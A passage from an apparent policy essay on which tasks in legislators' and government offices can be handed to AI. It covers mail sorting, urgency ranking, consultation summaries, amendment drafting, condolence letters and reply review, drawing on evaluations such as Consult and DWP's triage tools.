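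Caputo thinks AI could greatly improve Type 1 decisions and make the evidence behind Type 2 decisions easier to produce and understand. For Type 3 decisions, he thinks AI should show people what the choice is and who would gain or lose, then leave the choice to them. Otherwise he fears "values laundering", in which a system that looks neutral hides a choice between values. This happened to the health minister when the software entered the price of the coastal site as an ordinary cost.

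Caputo's types fit the steps within a decision better than they fit whole decisions, because setting an air quality standard, like setting bail, involves both an estimate and a choice between values. His own remedy applies to individual steps. He imagines an AI system that tells legislators what value for a human life and what discount on future harm an agency's conclusion depends on, then shows how the conclusion changes with other figures.

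### Five questions about a task

The arguments about judgment, conviction and public defence suggest five questions that an office can ask about any step in its work:

1. Is there an answer that someone can check?
2. Does the step choose between values or between people?
3. Would a named person have to defend it?
4. Does the person on the receiving end expect the officeholder's own view?
5. Can someone find an error and undo it?

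Frameworks for handing work to AI in any organisation cover the first and last of these well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) classifies tasks partly by how hard the result is to verify, whether its effects are reversible, and how subjective the task is. A mathematical proof is easy to verify, while open-ended research takes a lot of trust or expensive supervision. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily people can check the output, how serious an error would be, and how well AI has done on that kind of task before. A table converts the four ratings into a level of autonomy.

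These four ratings leave out the mandate that voters give to the person they elect. For example, when a member votes as her party instructs, the task is perfectly defined and anyone can check the result. Software that had entered such votes for years without a mistake would earn the top rating for experience. An error would be serious, but HAIF still does not mark this combination of ratings as restricted for AI.

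The other three questions fill that gap. If a step chooses between values or people, or if someone affected by it would reasonably want reasons, a person has to make the choice while it is still possible to refuse. That person can often be a caseworker, but it has to be the officeholder if the recipient expects the officeholder's own view. The harder it is for people to check the step and undo mistakes, the more closely they need to watch the AI's part in it.

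The "reasonably want reasons" test is vague, but a stricter one would cover every task, since a minister may have to answer to Parliament even for an error as small as a misnumbered page.

### Ten tasks

| Task | Checkable answer? | Chooses between values or people? | Someone must defend it? | Own view expected? | Error found and undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a meeting | Yes | No | Rarely | No | Yes, with the recording |
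| Translating a letter | Mostly | Rarely | Rarely | No | If someone knows both languages |
| Scheduling | Mostly | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Usually |
| Sorting mail | Mostly | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Only if someone looks |
| Summarising a consultation | Partly | Yes, in the choice of themes | Yes | No | Until the decision |
| Ranking urgent casework | Often only afterwards | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes too late |
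| Drafting an amendment | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until it passes |
| Condolence letter | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Hardly |
| Speech on a free vote | Only its facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | By a public correction |
| The vote itself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

Transcription and most translation are administrative help, and the office loses nothing by handing them over if it keeps the originals. Finding a free slot in the schedule is also administrative, because the answer can be checked. But if the manager of the local hospice and a lobbyist for a private care company want the same half hour, choosing between them has no checkable answer and is no longer just administrative help. The vote is a reserved decision by every criterion, while the other six tasks need more argument.

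### Sorting mail and ranking urgent cases

Caputo would require agencies to document their AI systems in detail, but he considers some too trivial to need it, such as one that sorts incoming mail. That seems right for the sorting tool at the British Foreign Office (FCDO). *Correspondence Triage*, FCDO's official record of the tool, reports an average of 30,540 emails a month. The member of staff who receives each message can overwrite the tool's category, so a mistake takes a few seconds to fix.

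Using AI to sort letters is riskier in a legislator's office, because sorting also determines what the member hears about. Kevin Frazier, a former Senate intern, still makes a good case for it in *In Defense of 'AI Mark'*, published in The Fulcrum. Hundreds of people may send the same letter urging a vote, and nobody needs to read it hundreds of times. Frazier writes that the realistic alternative to software is often a large group of undergraduate interns. But an intern who reads a campaign letter to the end will notice that the sender has added something about a hospice bed. A model can catch this too, if the office asks it to show whatever a sender has added to the standard text. This is easy to check, and it is a better use of the model than asking it which letters matter.

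Ranking by urgency is harder. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) handles about two million messages a month from people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that flags messages that may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer them sooner. According to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025), the tool catches 79.7% of the messages it should flag, and 15.3% of its flags are correct.

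Suppose a tool with the same rates worked in a member's office that gets ten urgent letters a week. It would flag about eight of them, miss two, and raise 44 false alarms. The eight people are better off than if they had waited their turn, and a caseworker can look through the 52 flagged letters in a morning. The two people it missed may be worse off than if the office had no tool, because the 44 false alarms have gone ahead of them and the staff believe they have dealt with the emergencies.

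The office can limit that harm by having a person read every letter within a set time, such as two working days. A low ranking could then delay a letter by a few hours, but not indefinitely. DWP's similar tool for paper mail, the *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, scans about 25,000 letters a day, and having people read that many promptly would be expensive. A caseworker should also set the order among the urgent letters, since the family facing eviction on Friday may want to know why the hospice bed came first.

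### Summarising a consultation

The best evidence on this task comes from a test of Consult, the British tool that sorted the responses on water reform. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Some of them work for the government unit that built the tool. Consult proposes themes for each question, and officials revise them. A language model then matches every response to the themes, and in this test six reviewers checked each match.

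The reviewers changed nothing in 60% of responses. Consult's average F1 score was 0.76 out of 1. The score combines the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer assigns themes A and C and the tool assigns only A, the shares are 0.5 and 1, and the score is 2/(1/0.5 + 1/1), or about 0.67. In an earlier test, two human reviewers who coded the same responses scored 0.81 against each other and agreed exactly 62% of the time, so the tool came close to human agreement.

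Makinson and colleagues call the effect on the ranking of themes negligible. It mostly was, but on one question the tool found theme A in 318 responses and theme B in 277, while the reviewers' final counts were 250 for A and 329 for B. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer from the tool than from the reviewers.

The tool was also poor at identifying responses that fitted none of the themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 times for the reviewers, who sometimes used it by mistake or to mark a negative tone. If this happened in a consultation on assisted dying, an objection raised by only a few specialists in end-of-life care might be lost.

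That makes the list of themes the part that most needs a person. The Scottish officials split a theme about all protected characteristics, the traits that discrimination law covers, into one for each, because they knew what decisions the analysis was for. But they found the work exhausting, and said afterwards that they should have trusted the tool's first list more. Some of the points they had marked as "Other" were in its original long list. So the person's role here may be to notice what was dropped from the shortened list rather than to write a better one.

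Someone also has to decide how much each comment counts. Caputo suggests that agencies group comments by the issues they raise and publish the weights they use. Identical letters might count as a sign of how many people care, but not as separate pieces of technical evidence. Weighting comments favors some people over others, and publishing the weights at least lets people object if their comments count for less.

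### Drafting an amendment

The case for AI is strongest where the draft has to fit existing law. Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public in Estonia built an AI tool to find mistakes in legislation. It found a flaw that let online casinos avoid tax, costing about €2 million a month. New Zealand's drafting office has tested using AI to write first drafts of the notes that explain each clause. An expert can compare each note with its clause, so Schmitz and Bryson's second condition is easy to meet.

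The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and point out overlaps, and people can check its work. But the tool also flags amendments that may be attempts to delay a bill by swamping it with changes (filibustering). Whether a senator means to improve a bill or block it is a judgment about a colleague, which that senator would want to dispute. Staff who see the flag first may read the amendment less carefully.

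For the assisted dying amendment, the office could let the model draft freely and ask it to list every choice that the wording makes. The list would include the change from six months to twelve, and might include who counts as having a neurodegenerative disease, which the member may not have realised was open. She then settles each item herself. Because the same model writes the draft and the list, the list may omit a choice that the model treats as standard. A drafting lawyer or an opponent of the bill is more likely to spot the omission.

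### Condolence letters and speeches

Sending a condolence letter exercises no power over anybody, so the arguments about mandates and public defence don't apply. The only reason to leave the letter to a human is that the reader expects the sender to have thought about her loss. Joris Krijger, an AI ethicist who criticised Rob Jetten's emotional posts for this reason, told EenVandaag that AI is best used to correct what you have written yourself.

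There is some case for using AI to write these letters. Watts, who drafted around 100 official replies as a civil servant, complains that the system already puts a timely response ahead of a meaningful one. A widow who gets a warm letter from a model may be better off than one who gets a cold letter from an overworked official, or nothing. A member who struggles with writing might also express real sympathy better with help. Still, this is a rare case where a letter the member writes herself can be better even if it is less well written. If she can manage only three plain sentences, she should send those, and if she has no time to think about the person at all, her office can write in its own name.

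A model can help with the part of a free-vote speech that is argument. In June 2026 Steve Yemm, a Labour MP, told MPs to ask whether technology was serving society or society was serving technology, in a speech that a detector classed as wholly AI-written. Unlike most heavy users, he freely told The Economist that his office uses AI for speeches, according to its article *AI-written speeches are taking over politics*. If the position is his, he can defend it when another member intervenes.

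The personal part of a speech is closer to a condolence letter. The Economist quotes one MP's recollection of the Hillsborough stadium disaster: "It was not simply a tattoo; it was a promise". The memory may well be real, but the sentence follows a chatbot formula, and listeners who recognise the formula will wonder whether the memory is real. A member who speaks about her mother's death would do well to write that paragraph herself and use the model for the clause about safeguards.

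### An office with 500 emails a week

Suppose an office gets 500 emails a week, and 200 of them need an individual reply. If a caseworker takes ten minutes to write each one, the replies take 33 hours and 20 minutes, nearly one full-time job. Ten minutes is quick compared with the Department for Education, where a reply took about 30 minutes before it had an AI tool, including time to look through the relevant documents, according to DfE's *Correspondence Drafter*. The tool drafts a reply in one minute, according to Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails*, and a member of staff must then review it.

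If a model drafts all 200 replies in the member's office, a caseworker who spends 30 seconds reviewing each one needs 100 minutes a week. At three minutes each, the review takes ten hours. Compared with writing the replies by hand, the quick review appears to save 31 hours and 40 minutes, and the slow one saves 23 hours and 20 minutes.

At 240 words a minute, a caseworker can read 120 words in 30 seconds. If the constituent's letter is 400 words and the draft reply is 250, reading both takes about two minutes and 40 seconds, so a 30-second review can't establish whether the draft answers the letter. A three-minute review would leave only about 20 seconds to think.

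The Scottish reviewers were faster, with a median of 23 seconds per response, but they had less to read and only had to tick themes. The responses that took them 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words. Those that took over a minute averaged 138 words, and the reviewers made more changes to them. So a quick review can be genuine if the text is short. An office can check its own records for the same pattern. If caseworkers spend 30 seconds on every draft regardless of length, they probably aren't reading the drafts.

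If the slow review also finds that 50 of the 200 drafts need rewriting at ten minutes each, the extra eight hours and 20 minutes cut the saving to 15 hours. This is still two working days a week, which undermines the claim that checking must take more time than it saves. But the saving depends on the length of the letters. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* reports that the head of a body for council lawyers told the Guardian that complaints used to run to about two pages and that most are now ten times longer. Twenty pages would take a caseworker over half an hour to read. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* notes that some councils use AI to summarise such documents. The caseworker is then checking one model's reply against another model's summary.

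Suppose that a model also sorts the 500 emails and gets 3% wrong, or 15 a week. If the mistakes are spread evenly, nine campaign emails go to a caseworker, who wastes a few minutes, and six people who needed an individual reply get a standard one or none. Over a year, about 310 people who asked their representative for help don't get it, and most will assume that she didn't care. The mistakes probably won't be spread evenly, though. A letter that mixes a campaign with a personal plea is easier to misfile than a plain request about a passport, so the hospice letter has a less than 97% chance of being sorted correctly.

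### Practices for a small office

Some habits can keep the reserved parts of this work with people, and each has a price.

The member can write down her position before she consults AI. Experiments on delayed AI advice give this practice some support, and for a free vote it might take ten minutes. But her first view may be ignorant, and she may defend it out of pride once she has written it down. She has no view to write down on the fifty fisheries amendments. She could instead write down what she cares about, such as keeping every port open and protecting small boats' share of the catch, and then ask the model which amendments affect either.

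The office can record who decided and why. A useful entry has a name, one sentence of reasons and, if possible, the fact that would have changed the decision. At a minute per entry, recording 200 letters a week would take more than three hours, so it makes sense only for the few decisions that someone is likely to question. The record can leak, and a model can write convincing entries for decisions that nobody considered. A junior caseworker can also be blamed for choices she had no time or authority to refuse, because her name is on them. Offices could also check whether reviewers use their discretion in practice, a question that Caputo's documents for agencies would include. If a caseworker has changed none of the last 200 drafts, someone should check whether the drafts were that good.

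In the illustrative office, 297 emails end up in the standard-reply pile, and six of them don't belong there. Reading a random 30 takes ten minutes at 20 seconds each, but the sample will include at least one of the six in slightly under half of all weeks. Over a few months, sampling will show roughly how often the sorting fails, though it will find very few of the misplaced emails. Skimming the whole pile would find more of them and take about 100 minutes, as long as the quick review of drafts. Since a caseworker can read only 80 words in 20 seconds, they should start with whatever the sender added to the campaign text.

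Finally, the office can disclose what AI did. In public research for the UK government's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence*, participants preferred the fullest disclosure they were shown. One sample label stated that AI had helped to draft the reply and added, "It has been fully checked by a human". That would be false after a 30-second review, so using the label commits the office to the ten hours, which may be the best reason to use it. One drawback is some loss of trust, particularly for letters that call for empathy, where participants were more sceptical of AI. Another is the temptation to drop the label when it becomes awkward. Jetten's party backed labels for all AI-generated content in its programme for the 2024 European elections, ABC Color reports, yet the public learned of the party's own use of AI in posts from a newspaper. Dutch government guidance from 2025 also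 called for labels and ruled out copying AI text wholesale, according to Joop.

### Tasks that move across the line

A sceptic could say that sorting tasks is pointless because the office's division between human and AI work won't last. For example, officials checked every response in the Scottish test of Consult, but the UK government afterwards announced in a press release that the tool would soon work on major consultations without officials checking every response. The reviewers themselves had wanted to check only a share of responses, though they were uneasy about trusting the output with no human checks.

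The change is defensible for matching responses to themes. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 on responses about water reform, while human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other. Matching is a question of competence, so the line should move as the evidence improves. Under HAIF's sensible rule, a system is given more freedom only on the basis of its record on that kind of task. But no such record gives a system the authority to decide how much each response counts or to cast the vote.

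An office could revisit the five questions every few months, and whenever it gives a tool new access or the supplier replaces the model. That might take half a day, and a busy office will be tempted to skip it. It helps to write the policy about choices ("a person decides who gets the meeting") rather than tasks ("AI may do the scheduling"), because a new tool can take over a task without anyone reconsidering who makes the choices involved.

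Even a well-drawn line leaves a problem, because routine work informs the decisions that the member keeps. The MP for Surrey Heath writes in Woking News & Mail's *Inside the engine room driving an MP's work* that "my caseworkers tell me what matters locally", and that this shapes what he raises in Parliament. Suppose six families write about hospice beds in one month. A caseworker who reads all six letters will probably mention it to the member. A model could correctly file each letter as a separate case, and the member might never hear that the district is short of beds unless somebody asked the model to look for patterns.
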